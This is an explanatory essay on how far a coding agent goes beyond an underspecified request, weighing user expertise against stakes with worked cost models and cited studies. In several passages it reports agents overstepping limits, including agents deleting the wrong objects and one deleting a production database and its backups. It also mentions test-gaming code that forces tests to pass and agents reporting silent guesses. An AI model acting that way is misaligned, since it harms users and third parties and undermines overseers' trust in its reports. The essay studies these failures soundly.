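# How much a coding agent should infer: user expertise, stakes and predictability

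## What a coding agent does when a request leaves things out

A coding agent is an AI system that reads and edits files, runs commands and tests, and carries out software tasks over many steps. People use coding agents to write new programs, repair old ones and operate software that already has customers. Users describe the work in ordinary language and nearly always leave out something that matters. The agent then has to fill the gap, ask about it or leave it alone. Its latitude is how far it may go beyond the words of a request by inference without asking first. Companies that build coding agents have to decide whether latitude should depend on who is asking, what the software is for, both, or neither.

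Willison's *What is agentic engineering?* settles on the definition that agents "run tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A program called the harness sends the user's request and a list of tools to a language model, runs whichever tool the model calls for, returns the result to the model, and repeats. One of a coding agent's tools executes code, so the agent can check whether what it wrote works. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, gives the example of the request "fix the failing tests", for which the agent might run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. Through the harness, the agent can issue any command that the user could type at a terminal, including commands that alter a live database.

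Requests to coding agents are short partly because the agents' makers encourage it. Anthropic advises users to delegate as they would to a capable colleague and says they needn't name files or commands. This is reasonable, because a user who spelled out every decision would save little by delegating. But users also leave things out because they don't know those things matter. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks the agent to add a module that retries the payment. The logs show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through and only the confirmation was lost, so a plain retry charges the customer twice. The owner would have mentioned this had they known. In a sample of 100 real sessions, more than half of the opening requests omitted something that later proved necessary.

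### Four responses to one request

A request is underspecified when it fits several different pieces of work and the user would accept only some of them. Suppose the owner of an app types "clean up the inactive users". The owner could want the agent to hide those accounts from the list on the screen, archive them by moving their rows from the user table to a separate one, deactivate them by blocking the login but keeping the data, or delete them. "Inactive" could also mean a month without a login, a year without one, or an account that somebody has already marked as inactive.

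One option is for the agent to follow the request as literally as it can. Asked to "clean up" a table, it removes the rows marked inactive and stops. It does not check whether old invoices refer to those rows, because the user didn't mention invoices. Even then, the agent has to choose what "clean up" means, which is why a purely literal response is often impossible.

A coding agent can make a silent guess, choosing for the user without reporting the choice. For example, an agent asked to clean up a user table might decide that a year without a login counts as inactive, delete 400 accounts, and report only that the table is clean. This is the quickest approach if the user wanted exactly that.

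With a stated assumption, the agent makes the same kind of choice but reports it so that the user can correct it. The agent deactivates the 400 accounts, explains that it took "inactive" to mean no login for a year and "clean up" to mean blocking access while keeping the data, and says how to reverse the change. This works only if the owner reads and understands the report and the change can still be reversed.

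The agent can also settle what the user meant by asking a clarifying question, such as "Should I hide, archive, deactivate or delete them, and after how long?" Coding agents also use permission prompts, but these only let the user approve or reject a single action, such as a database command, before it runs. A user who cannot read the command may approve it without learning which of the four meanings the agent has chosen. In plan mode, the agent proposes its work for approval before it changes anything, so the user can see its assumptions while they are still easy to correct.

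Developers' written guidance tends to mix these responses. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published account of how its models should behave, tells the model to offer a safe guess where it can, state its assumptions, and ask where appropriate. (OpenAI revised the document in August 2026, mostly on other topics, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026).) One of its worked examples is similar to the user table case. A user asks the assistant to clean up their email by unsubscribing from unread newsletters and deleting old promotional messages. In the reply that OpenAI approves of, the assistant offers to show the list of newsletters first and to archive the messages instead of deleting them. Archiving is milder than the deletion the user asked for, so inferring beyond a request can lead an agent to do less as well as more.

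When nobody stops them, coding agents mostly guess. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five combinations of model and harness on 69 operations tasks, with confirmation switched off. Many were clean-up jobs, such as deleting stale branches or old build files, and each was worded in 32 ways, from fully explicit to vague. Among the runs in which an agent acted, between 55.8% and 67.8% touched the wrong object or went further than the task needed. Vague targets did the most damage. When the wording named a unique target, 67.9% of these runs did the right thing and nothing more. That fell to 8.6% at the vaguest level, where phrases such as "the old one" fitted several candidates.

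Refusals were rare in all five combinations, at 2.5% of runs or fewer, while the rate of asking questions ranged from 1.7% to 44.5%. One model asked in 31.8% of runs under its maker's own harness and in 10.5% under another, so whether an agent asks or guesses depends partly on the software around the model. The models Ji and colleagues tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini, are well behind the best of late 2026, and the exact rates have probably changed since.

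### Too literal and too liberal

An agent can read its owner's request too literally or too liberally. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith describe the character and conduct Anthropic wants from its Claude models. They ask the model to attend to several layers of what a person wants, including immediate desires, which are the specific outcomes the person is asking for, "interpreted neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for a word that means happy may want several to choose from, so offering only one takes the request too literally. Someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want its content rewritten, so changing the content takes the request too liberally.

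Askell and Carlsmith distinguish a user's immediate desire from their final goals, the deeper objectives that prompted the request. In their coding example, a user who asks for one bug to be fixed presumably wants the whole program to work, so the model should point out other bugs it notices, but not necessarily fix them. Users also have background desiderata, which are standards they hold without thinking to mention them, such as staying in the programming language the project already uses. If the user asks the model to edit code so that the tests stop failing, and it finds no good general solution, it should tell the user. It should not write code that recognises the tests and forces them to pass, since that would meet the literal request but defeat its purpose. Askell and Carlsmith want the model to ask when there is "genuine ambiguity", but they list needless questions on simple agentic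 tasks among the ways of being annoying.

In the user table example, the agent interprets the request too literally if it deletes the rows but leaves invoices that still refer to them. It interprets the request too liberally if it also redesigns the table, writes a job that purges accounts every month and emails the people affected. The owner might welcome any of these additions but didn't ask for them.

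Liu and colleagues argue that an agent should treat the instruction as evidence of what the task requires, and should satisfy requirements the user does not yet know about. Their position is closer to the stricter one above than it first appears, because an agent can be strict about adding new work and still be thorough about the conditions of the work it was given. For example, a retry module does not work unless it charges each customer once, whereas fixing a second bug elsewhere in the program is a separate piece of work. Many cases are harder to classify. If half the invoices already point at missing users, repairing them could be considered either part of the clean-up or another job.

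### What to build, how to build it, and what happens on the way

A coding agent can have wide latitude in one respect and little in another. It may have latitude over what to build, including which of the four meanings applies and which accounts count. It may have latitude over how to build it, such as whether to add a status column or a second table, and whether to write a script or run a single command. Many engineers have strong opinions about these choices, though most owners have none. The agent may also have latitude over side effects, the changes it causes along the way, such as sending emails, using a stored password or running the command against the live database instead of a copy.

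OpenAI's guidance treats filling in missing details separately from causing side effects. The *Model Spec* calls for an agreed scope that covers which sub-goals the assistant may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when it must pause. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes an agent that fills in details by itself but carefully controls its effects on the world.

Experimental evidence supports distinguishing gaps in the goal from gaps in the constraints. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 tasks and made either the goal, the context or the constraints ambiguous or missing. They recorded 20,160 runs across five models and four harnesses. Gaps in the goal cut the share of completed tasks by 57.2 percentage points, partly because agents that sensibly stopped to ask got no answer. Gaps in the constraints cut completion by only 2.1 points, but compliance with the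 original task's constraints fell by 73 points.

The size of that last drop is unsurprising, since an agent can hardly obey a rule that nobody gave it, but it still matters for the user, who sees a finished job in both cases. A wrong guess about the goal tends to show up in the result, as when the owner opens the list and finds the wrong people gone, whereas a wrong guess about side effects may leave the result looking perfect and can also be harder to undo. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, but Anthropic warns that this mechanism cannot restore databases or deployments.

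### Who is asking, and for what software

The user may never look at the code. In February 2025 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, described in a post a way of working he called "vibe coding", in which users talk to the AI, accept every change, paste error messages back without comment, and "forget that the code even exists". Karpathy thought it was good enough for throwaway weekend projects. Fowler (2026), in *Vibe Coding*, uses the term in the same sense and recommends the practice for disposable software with a small audience. A vibe coder is someone who builds software by describing it to an AI and judges the result by using it, reading little or none of the code.

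Engineers at the other end use the same agents but take responsibility for the results. Willison (2025), in *Vibe engineering*, contrasted the "fast, loose and irresponsible" way of building with the work of seasoned professionals, who plan, test, review and stay accountable for the software. Willison proposed calling the professional approach "vibe engineering", but "agentic engineering" became the preferred term. The two approaches have since begun to converge in Willison's own work, according to *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like* (Willison, 2026).

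Karpathy is an expert, so a "vibe coder" is not necessarily a novice. *Exploring Student-AI Interactions in Vibe Coding* (Geng, Mulla and colleagues, 2025) describes how 19 students built a web application with an AI platform. Nine were from an introductory programming course and ten from an advanced one. Both groups rarely opened the code, but the advanced students were much more likely to include relevant details of the app and its code in their requests. The sample is small and comes from one university, but it suggests that more skilled programmers write more informative requests even when they rarely read the code.

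Skill also varies from task to task. Task expertise, meaning how well a user understands the particular task, can be low even in someone who has programmed for twenty years. For example, an engineer who builds games may know nothing about payment timeouts.

The stakes of a request are the harm that follows if the agent guesses wrong and nobody notices in time. They are usually far higher in a production system, which real users, data or money depend on, than in a prototype, which is built to try an idea before any real users or data depend on it.

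A coding agent could infer more for novices and less for experienced engineers, or it could infer more in prototypes and less in production systems. Applied to the user table, these rules agree for a novice's prototype and an experienced engineer's production system, but they conflict for a novice's production system and an experienced engineer's prototype. The consequences of a wrong guess and of an unneeded question differ in each of the four cases.

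| Who asks | Software | What "clean up the inactive users" would touch | Adjusting by expertise | Adjusting by stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Prototype | A shop owner's trial booking app, with twenty invented accounts | Infer more | Infer more |
| Novice | Production system | The same app a year later, with 3,000 customers and their bookings | Infer more | Infer less |
| Experienced engineer | Prototype | A weekend experiment full of test data | Infer less | Infer more |
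| Experienced engineer | Production system | A company's live customer database | Infer less | Infer less |

The shop owner with 3,000 customers is the hardest case because they are the least able to supply the missing detail and among those with the most to lose from a bad guess. Some people would reverse every entry in the expertise column.

There are four competing views on how much a coding agent should infer when a request leaves things out. The first, latitude by need, is that it should infer more for people who cannot program, since they cannot fill the gaps themselves. The second, latitude by competence, is that it should infer more for experienced users, since they can spot and repair a wrong guess. The third is that stakes should decide, so the agent guesses freely when a mistake would matter little and holds back otherwise, whoever is asking. The fourth is that the agent should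 behave the same way for everyone by default and let users change that behaviour through settings and instructions.

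## When to guess and when to ask: a worked cost model

To choose between guessing and asking, an agent can compare the average loss each would cause the user. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) set out this comparison for software in which either the person or the program can take the next step. Horvitz applied it in LookOut, a program that read the user's open email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut could then do nothing, ask, or open the calendar and fill in the appointment.

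### Horvitz's thresholds

Horvitz starts with acting and doing nothing. The user either wants the service or doesn't, which makes four possible outcomes, and each gets a utility between 0 and 1 according to how good it is for the user. The expected utility of an option is the average of its two outcomes, weighted by how likely each is. If p is the probability that the user wants the service, then:

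expected utility of acting = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

expected utility of doing nothing = p × u(nothing, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(nothing, unwanted)

Suppose, using invented values, that filling in an appointment is worth 1 if the user wanted it and 0 if they didn't, while doing nothing is worth 0.4 if the user wanted help and 0.8 if they didn't. If p is the probability that the user wants help, the expected value of acting is p and the expected value of doing nothing is 0.8 − 0.4p. The two are equal at p ≈ 0.57, so the program should act only when p is higher than that.

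Asking usually bothers a user who doesn't want an appointment less than making one would, but it is slower than just making an appointment the user wants. Say asking is worth 0.9 to a user who wants the appointment and 0.6 to one who doesn't, or 0.6 + 0.3p on average. The program should then do nothing when p is below 0.29, ask when p is between 0.29 and 0.86, and act when p is above 0.86.

These thresholds depend on the user's situation. Someone absorbed in other work loses more from an unwanted action, so the program should be surer before it acts. Someone in a hurry loses more when the program fails to help, so it should act even when it is less sure. LookOut had default utilities, but users could change them or set the two thresholds directly. *CATWAY* (2026) uses a similar pair of thresholds for robots that can execute an instruction, ask about it or refuse it. Under the paper's costs,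 a robot that thinks an instruction is either clear or unsafe should execute it only if the chance that it is unsafe is below one in nineteen.

### The cost of a guess and the cost of a question

A coding agent's user has already asked for something, so doing nothing is seldom a serious option, and the model below leaves it out. The agent is unsure which piece of work the user wants, and the damage from a wrong guess depends heavily on whether the user notices it, so the model treats noticing separately. The model is only an illustration. All its quantities are assumed, and it measures losses in minutes of the user's time.

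| Symbol | Meaning | Novice | Experienced engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the agent's guess is right | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| d | Chance that the user notices a wrong guess in time | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| R | Cost of undoing an error the user notices | 5 | 2 |
| H | Harm from an error nobody notices in time | 20 in a prototype, 2,000 in production | The same |
| A | Cost of being interrupted by a question | 2 | 2 |
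| a | Chance that the user's answer settles the matter | 0.4 | 0.95 |

Some evidence supports the direction of the differences between the two users, but not their size. In *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025), a study of people taking a test with an AI assistant, experts were more likely than non-experts to recognise and ignore the assistant's false statements. That supports a higher d for the engineer. As for a, *I don't know anything about laptops!* (2026) tested a digital shopping adviser that asked people about their preferences, and one novice wanted more information about the computer terms it used. A shop owner might feel the same about "Should I archive or deactivate them?"

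If the guess is wrong, the user notices with probability d and pays R, or fails to notice with probability 1 − d and pays H. The average loss from a wrong guess is therefore L = dR + (1 − d)H. A guess is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of guessing is:

G = (1 − p)(dR + (1 − d)H)

Asking always costs A. With probability a the answer settles the matter, the agent does the right thing and there is no further loss. Otherwise the agent is no wiser and has to guess after all, at an expected cost of G. So asking costs A + (1 − a)G in total. The agent should ask when this is less than G. Subtracting (1 − a)G from both sides leaves a simple rule, which is to ask when:

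A < aG

The right-hand side is the expected loss that the question prevents. For the novice with a prototype, L is 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 20 = 15.5 minutes and G is 0.3 × 15.5 = 4.65 minutes. A question prevents 40% of G, or 1.86 minutes, but takes 2 minutes, so the agent should guess. The other cases use the same calculation.

| Case | Cost of guessing (G) | Loss a question prevents (aG) | Cost of asking | Better choice | Guess only if p is above |
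|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, prototype | 4.7 | 1.9 | 4.8 | Guess | 0.68 |
| Engineer, prototype | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.1 | Guess | 0.45 |
| Novice, production | 420 | 168 | 254 | Ask | 0.996 |
| Engineer, production | 61 | 57.5 | 5 | Ask | 0.990 |

The agent should guess in both prototypes and ask in both production systems. The novice's prototype is nearly a tie, since guessing saves only about eight seconds. The last column, found by solving the rule for p, shows how sure the agent must be for guessing to be the better choice.

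### Expertise pulls both ways

In production, a question prevents an expected loss of 57.5 minutes for the engineer and 168 minutes for the novice. The novice gives worse answers, which is a reason for the agent to guess more, but also notices errors less often, which is a stronger reason to ask. If the engineer answered as poorly as the novice and nothing else changed, a question would prevent only 24 minutes of expected loss. If the engineer instead noticed errors as rarely as the novice, it would prevent 399 minutes.

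With these numbers the checking matters more, so the agent should be readier to ask the novice. Different numbers could easily reverse this. If the novice's answers settled the matter less than about 14% of the time, a question in production would be worth more to the engineer. The same happens if errors are equally obvious to both, as wrong guesses about the goal often are. At d = 0.9, a question to the novice prevents only about 25 minutes of loss. Whether the agent should infer more for novices or for engineers therefore depends partly on what kind of error is likely.

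Noticing an error also helps only if it is easy to correct. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that considers possible answers to a question, estimates how much each would improve its next action, and asks only if the expected improvement is worth the trouble. It does the same for corrections a user might offer after it acts. When users could correct its answers, a version running on a small language model asked fewer questions and needed less clarification overall, while the rival methods needed more. This is the engineer's situation, with a high d and a low R. However, the users were simulated, and a simulated user who knows the right answer is better at spotting mistakes than a shop owner looking at a database.

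The formula also assumes that a poor answer does no harm. In practice a novice may say "delete them" because it sounds like the tidy option, and the agent will then be confidently wrong. Let w be the chance that an answer misleads the agent in this way. Asking now costs A + (1 − a − w)G + wL, and the agent should ask only when:

A < aG − wpL

The new term is the loss from replacing a guess that would have been right with a wrong answer. For the novice in production, asking stops being worthwhile once w reaches about 0.17. Raising the stakes hardly raises this threshold, because a larger H increases the harm from misleading answers in the same proportion as the benefit from useful ones. An agent that asks a novice a technical question about a live system and then simply follows the answer could do worse than one that never asked.

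### Where stakes decide, and where they don't

Moving from prototype to production multiplies the value of a question by about 90 for the novice and 53 for the engineer, while changing the user multiplies it by three at most. Stakes matter more than the user here largely because H is assumed to be 100 times higher in production. That may be fair for a live customer database, but much of the work on a production system is on things like the wording of a help page, where a mistake would do little harm.

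According to the formula, the agent should start asking the novice questions when H reaches about 22 minutes, and the engineer when it reaches about 52. Between those values the choice depends on expertise, and the agent should ask the novice but guess for the engineer. A small internal tool with a few forgiving users might well fall in this range.

Stakes also matter only when an error goes uncaught. If the engineer noticed every wrong guess in time, H would drop out of the calculation and the agent should guess even in production, because each mistake would take two minutes to undo. With H at 2,000, however, guessing is better only if the engineer catches more than 99.7% of errors.

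An agent that asks whenever its confidence falls below a fixed level will get many of these cases wrong. With a 90% cut-off, it would interrupt both prototype users at p = 0.7 for no benefit, and it would guess on both production systems at p = 0.95 when it should ask. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) criticise confidence cut-offs for this reason in *Value of Information*. They mixed an animal-guessing game, where a right answer earned 1 point, with medical diagnoses worth 10. An agent that weighed each question's expected benefit against the burden of asking it scored 14.14 in one setting, compared with 11.49 for the best cut-off they found. Current coding agents don't appear to weigh these well by themselves. When Ji and colleagues reworded their operations tasks so that the same action affected a shared or production system, the agents were almost as likely to act.

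The time an interruption takes can change the result too. Two minutes is about right for someone who is watching the agent and only has to read a question and reply, but far too low for someone who has moved on to other work. *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks* (Iqbal and Horvitz, 2007) recorded the computer use of 27 people at Microsoft for two weeks. Switching tasks because of an email or message alert took them nearly ten minutes on average, and they needed another 10 to 15 to get back to focused work. *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks* (Parnin and Rugaber) studied 10,000 recorded programming sessions and found that coding began within a minute in only 10% of them. If A is 25 minutes, the agent should still ask in both production cases. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites recovery times of 30 to 60 minutes for architecture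 and security work, and at 60 minutes guessing becomes slightly better than asking for the engineer in production.

The agent should ask more often when interruptions take less of the user's time. If a question took one minute instead of two, the agent should ask in both prototypes as well. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* that a person who is already waiting for an agent may lose little by being shown something relevant. But most of the 12 daily users they interviewed switched to another task during such waits, so the agent can't assume that anyone is there.

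Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, make a very similar calculation for a robot that has failed at a task and must either act on its own diagnosis or ask a person. They measure each outcome in retries. The right repair counts as 1, the wrong one as 11 including the second attempt, and a question as 3. The person answers correctly 80% of the time, unhelpfully 15% and wrongly 5%. The robot should ask if its diagnosis is less than 59% likely to be right. That threshold is 82% when a question counts as one retry and 24% when it counts as six. When it counts as ten, the robot should never ask. But the vision-language models they tested asked about as often when questions counted for four times as much.

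### Changing the situation instead

For the novice with a production system, asking is better than guessing but still leaves an expected loss of 254 minutes. Nearly all of it comes from a one-in-eight chance that the answer doesn't resolve the question, the agent then guesses wrong, and the owner doesn't notice. That mistake would lose 2,000 minutes, or more than 33 hours, and a small shop might not recover from it, so the agent should look for an alternative to both asking and guessing.

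The agent could run the clean-up on a copy of the database and show the owner the result, including the names of the customers who would be deleted and their bookings. If this raised the owner's chance of noticing a mistake from 0.3 to 0.9, the expected loss from guessing would fall from 420 minutes to 61, about the same as for the engineer without a preview. Asking a question as well would reduce it to about 39 minutes, plus the time spent looking at the preview.

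But the owner has to understand the preview. Unless it raises d to at least 0.58, it helps less than the question alone, and a screen of database commands probably wouldn't raise d that far. One interviewee without a technical background told Pu and colleagues, "I basically trust it." The team then tested a side panel that listed an agent's decisions. It helped some of the 16 participants notice things they had failed to specify, but it also increased mental workload.

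The agent can also choose an action that does less damage if its guess is wrong. Horvitz recommends "doing less" but doing it correctly when the program is uncertain. LookOut showed the whole week if it couldn't determine which day a message referred to. In the shop owner's case, the agent could deactivate the accounts instead of deleting them. Suppose the loss from an unnoticed mistake is then 100 minutes instead of 2,000. The expected loss from guessing is 21 minutes. Even if the milder action were certain to be wrong, the expected loss would be about 72 minutes, less than a third of that from asking first and then risking a deletion.

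Sometimes the agent can find the answer without asking the user. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of questions about intended behaviour that a project's tests or record of past issues already answer. If reading these raised p from 0.7 to 0.9, the novice's expected loss from a guess in production would fall to 140 minutes. This would save more than asking, and the owner would only have to wait a little.

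### What the model omits

The calculation covers only one decision, so it understates the value of asking. An agent that remembers how the owner defines "inactive" can often guess better next time, and the owner may become better at answering questions and checking the work.

Timing also matters within a single task. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave agents missing information at different points in a task. On one set of tasks with an unclear goal, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded was 0.78 when the information arrived a tenth of the way through, 0.50 at three tenths, and 0.40 when it never arrived. If an agent starts work and plans to ask later, the answer may have lost most of its value by then. Wang and colleagues show that an agent with other useful work to do can be better off asking sooner, since it can keep working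 while the user replies.

Each question also leaves the user with less attention for the others. The tenth question of an afternoon burdens the user more than the first, and by then they may be approving things without reading them, which lowers both a and d. Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts, according to an Anthropic figure that Ji and colleagues cite. Most of those commands were presumably fine, so the figure doesn't show how many bad ones got through, but it hardly suggests close attention. The problem grows when one person supervises several agents. Wang and colleagues prove that no score based only on each agent's own task can always identify the right question to answer first, because the best order depends on what the other agents are waiting for.

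Trust changes d as well. After a run of good guesses, the owner may stop checking, so the next mistake is less likely to be noticed. If they later discover that the agent guessed wrong without telling them, they may stop delegating, and neither R nor H includes that loss.

The most serious omission is that the model counts only the user's time, when much of the harm in a production system falls on other people. In 2026 an agent at the software company PocketOS was working on what was meant to be a test environment when it deleted the production database and its backups, disrupting the car-rental businesses that relied on them. Those businesses had no chance to answer a clarifying question. Adding their losses to H would strengthen the case for caution, even for an engineer who is happy to take the risk.

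## The case for inferring more for novices and less for experienced engineers

A shop owner who asks a coding agent for a page where customers can see their bookings probably won't add that each customer should see only their own. Owners leave this out because they don't know that a database needs a rule about who may read which rows, so somebody else has to supply one. An experienced engineer who asks for the same page without mentioning email reminders has probably thought of reminders and doesn't want them now. On the view called latitude by need, the agent should therefore fill in much more for the owner than for the engineer.

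### What a user's silence is worth

The argument treats silence as evidence of what the user wants, and a little probability makes it more exact. Suppose a fraction q of users would want some extra, and those who don't want it never mention it. A user knows that the extra is an option with probability k, and a user who knows about it and wants it asks for it with probability m. If the request doesn't mention it, the chance that the user wants it anyway is:

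q(1 − km) / (1 − qkm)

Suppose 60% of users would want a log of which accounts a clean-up changed. If an engineer has a 90% chance of knowing about such logs and a 90% chance of asking for one they know about and want, the probability that they want one falls from 60% to 22% when they don't ask. For a novice with only a 10% chance of knowing about logs, it falls to 58%. If an unwanted log is about as annoying as a missing one, the agent should write the log for the novice and skip it for the engineer.

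The numbers are invented, but k is probably lower for beginners. *More Than a Score* (2025), a study of how the detail in a prompt affects generated code, cites research in which new programmers often left vital details out of their prompts. *RealSWE* (2026), which tests coding agents on realistic requests, recommends that users state the behaviour they want when reporting a bug and their motivation when asking for a feature. It suggests that users may omit these details because they don't recognise their value or aren't clear about them themselves.

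Missing access rules are a problem in software that people build this way. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, audited 200 publicly deployed applications that AI had written almost entirely. They found at least one vulnerability in 91% of them, and broken access control was among the main kinds. They also cite an official vulnerability record for sites built with Lovable, a platform that turns descriptions into apps, where weak row-level rules let people read users' data without logging in. Deng and colleagues selected the applications by how much of the code AI had written, so some of the builders may well be engineers. Still, a shop owner is unlikely to request row-level rules, so an agent that waits for the request will probably leave them out.

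### Testing agents on incomplete requests

The best evidence that agents should infer requirements that a request doesn't state comes from Liu and colleagues. They sampled 100 sessions from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of coding sessions that open-source developers agreed to share. The sessions averaged 17 user messages. Annotators judged that 56% of the opening requests left out requirements that later proved necessary. They also judged that the agent could have inferred 52% of the useful requirements that users added later in those sessions.

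When judging what could be inferred, the annotators counted everything that had happened in the session by then, including error messages and the results of the agent's own work. Some requirements became inferable only after the agent had built something and it had gone wrong, so the finding does not mean that half of what users leave out is in the project from the start.

In the example of the shop with the failing checkout, an agent that builds only the retry module the owner asked for causes customers to be charged twice, then repairs the damage over several more rounds of complaints. If it reads the payment records first, it can deliver a fix the first time that completes the order with a single charge.

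Liu and colleagues based TiGanEval, a benchmark with 40 software engineering tasks and 24 research tasks, on this pattern. Each task has five fixed requirements, which the agent can discover from the project's code, its records or experiments. A language model plays the owner, with a partial and sometimes mistaken understanding of the project. If a question goes beyond that understanding, the simulated owner says it doesn't know. The opening request never covers more than two of the five requirements, and in 39% of the tasks it covers none. If the agent delivers work that breaks a requirement, the simulated owner describes what a person using it would notice, such as a double charge, and the agent can try again, up to a total of four deliveries.

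Each model worked under three conditions. In the full condition, the request spelled out all five requirements. In the partial condition, the agent received the owner's incomplete request and was told to treat it as evidence and investigate the project. In the literal condition, it received the incomplete request and was told to treat it as the complete specification and infer nothing more. The table gives first-delivery results for four of the models.

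| Model | Requirements met: literal | Partial | Full | Tasks with all five met: literal | Partial | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 34.7% | 68.8% | 92.2% | 3.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 47.5% | 69.4% | 94.1% | 10.9% | 28.1% | 81.3% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 41.6% | 58.4% | 93.1% | 9.4% | 10.9% | 78.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 25.9% | 41.6% | 84.1% | 0.0% | 3.1% | 60.9% |

When the eight frontier models received the partial request instead of the full one, the share of tasks with all five requirements met fell by 53 to 67 percentage points. The share of requirements met was 16 to 34 points higher when models treated the request as evidence than when they executed it literally. After four deliveries, the gap was still 7 to 24 points. The study included no Claude models and none of OpenAI's GPT-6 models, so the best current agents may do better.

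The models inferred requirements more easily when breaking one made something visibly fail. On the software tasks, where running the program tends to expose a violation, the models given the partial request met 56% to 81% as many requirements as they did with the full one. On the research tasks, where they mostly had to work out the requirements from the records, the range was 30% to 66%. The shop owner's access rule is more like the research requirements, because the booking page works without it.

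These results don't compare novices with engineers, and the simulated owners are not all novices. One of them, Marek, clearly knows a lot about servers but still needed an agent that would infer. Marek wants a nightly check on a group of servers, names the file to edit and the file to leave alone, and explains that a previous script raised false alarms because the machines had reported their settings in a different order. With the literal instructions, GPT-5.6-Luna met none of the five requirements in four attempts. It failed even the one Marek had stated, because the details were in the project's code. When it treated the request as evidence, it met one requirement on the first attempt and all five by the fourth.

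Data from real sessions supports the same conclusion. Baumann and colleagues used a language model to sort sessions by how the user behaved, and the most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who has a stable goal and corrects the agent's work meticulously. Users interrupted the agent or pushed back in about half of their prompts, while Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns. The users are early adopters with public repositories, and presumably most of them can program. If their opening requests leave out something necessary more than half the time, an engineer's silence about something can't always mean that the agent should leave it alone.

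TiGanEval is also a poor test of whether engineers would be better off with a more restrained agent. Its literal condition forbids the agent from inferring requirements from the project's documentation, which is stricter than almost anyone would want. Its score counts the requirements met, so it doesn't penalize an agent for adding changes that an engineer would have to read and might not want.

### What unrequested changes cost an engineer

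Experienced developers seem to want control over what an agent changes. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) watched 13 developers work with agents for 45 minutes each on tasks the developers chose, then interviewed them. They also surveyed 99 others. All the participants had at least three years of professional experience, and the study ran from August to October 2025.

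Nine of the 13 developers carefully reviewed every change the agent made, and all nine were working within their own expertise. Three others, working outside their expertise, let the agent drive the implementation and didn't necessarily read the code, though they watched its decisions closely and two refused packages it tried to install. The last developer was also working on unfamiliar code, but wrote the changes himself and got annoyed when the agent modified a file he was editing. Eight of the 13 said that agents might do more than they were asked, such as creating extra files, rewriting whole sections or installing unneeded packages.

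Many of the developers' omissions also seem deliberate. One developer wanted an app's users to be able to score annotations from 1 to 4. He or she named the data types to change, told the agent to ignore one panel for now, listed three steps, and asked for only the first. When a developer writes a request this specific, the agent has good reason to think that anything missing was left out on purpose. It has less reason to think so when the same developer is working outside their expertise and no longer knows what to mention.

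However, nine careful reviewers out of 13 is weak evidence about engineers in general, especially since they knew researchers were watching. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) reports a survey in which only 25% of 116 respondents said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it. Another 45% said they read it but expected to miss subtle errors, and 30% said they skimmed it or ran it immediately. People with more experience read more carefully, but the correlation was modest (0.27). Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that better agents may reduce the need for line-by-line review.

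Coding agents often change more code than a task needs, which gives reviewers more to read. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) studied 7,660 successful patches, or sets of code changes, from 18 models. They undid each block of changed code in turn, reran the task's tests, and counted the block as unneeded if the tests still passed. On a set of Python tasks called SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the original developer. About 11% of the blocks of program code in an average patch were unneeded. Reviewers can't safely skip these blocks, because 89% of them changed how the program behaved, for example by hiding an error on a similar input.

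But most of the extra edits were tests (61%) or documentation (13%) rather than program code. The agents' tests caught 68% of the bugs that Goel and colleagues planted, so many engineers would be glad to have them, even though they take time to read. By the same measure, the developers' own patches contained slightly more unneeded code than the agents' did. By a second measure, which also counted code as needed if it did something the developer's patch did, the agents' patches contained slightly more. On this evidence, an engineer who delegates to an agent gets a lot of tests they didn't ask for, but not much more unneeded code than a colleague would write.

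### Engineers don't want a literal agent either

Few engineers would want a colleague who did only what a request literally said. Edward Yang, in *The gap between a Helpful Assistant and a Senior Engineer*, imagines asking an agent for a simple terminal calculator. If the agent also added a test suite, a crash reporter and usage tracking, the user would be appalled. But if the user planned to release the calculator publicly, leaving out the tests would be negligent. Usage tracking would be wildly inappropriate in an open-source calculator that runs only on the user's machine, but it could make sense in a company tool whose users had all agreed to it.

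Yang argues that a senior engineer works out which of these situations they are in and does what it calls for, even if nobody asked. Someone hired to lead a big project would first read the code and documents, talk to people, and take on small tasks until they understood it. Yang offers no data and thinks an agent that behaved this way might surprise users. The argument is still a problem for latitude by need, because on Yang's account the right amount of unrequested work depends on the project, so the same engineer would want different amounts for different calculators.

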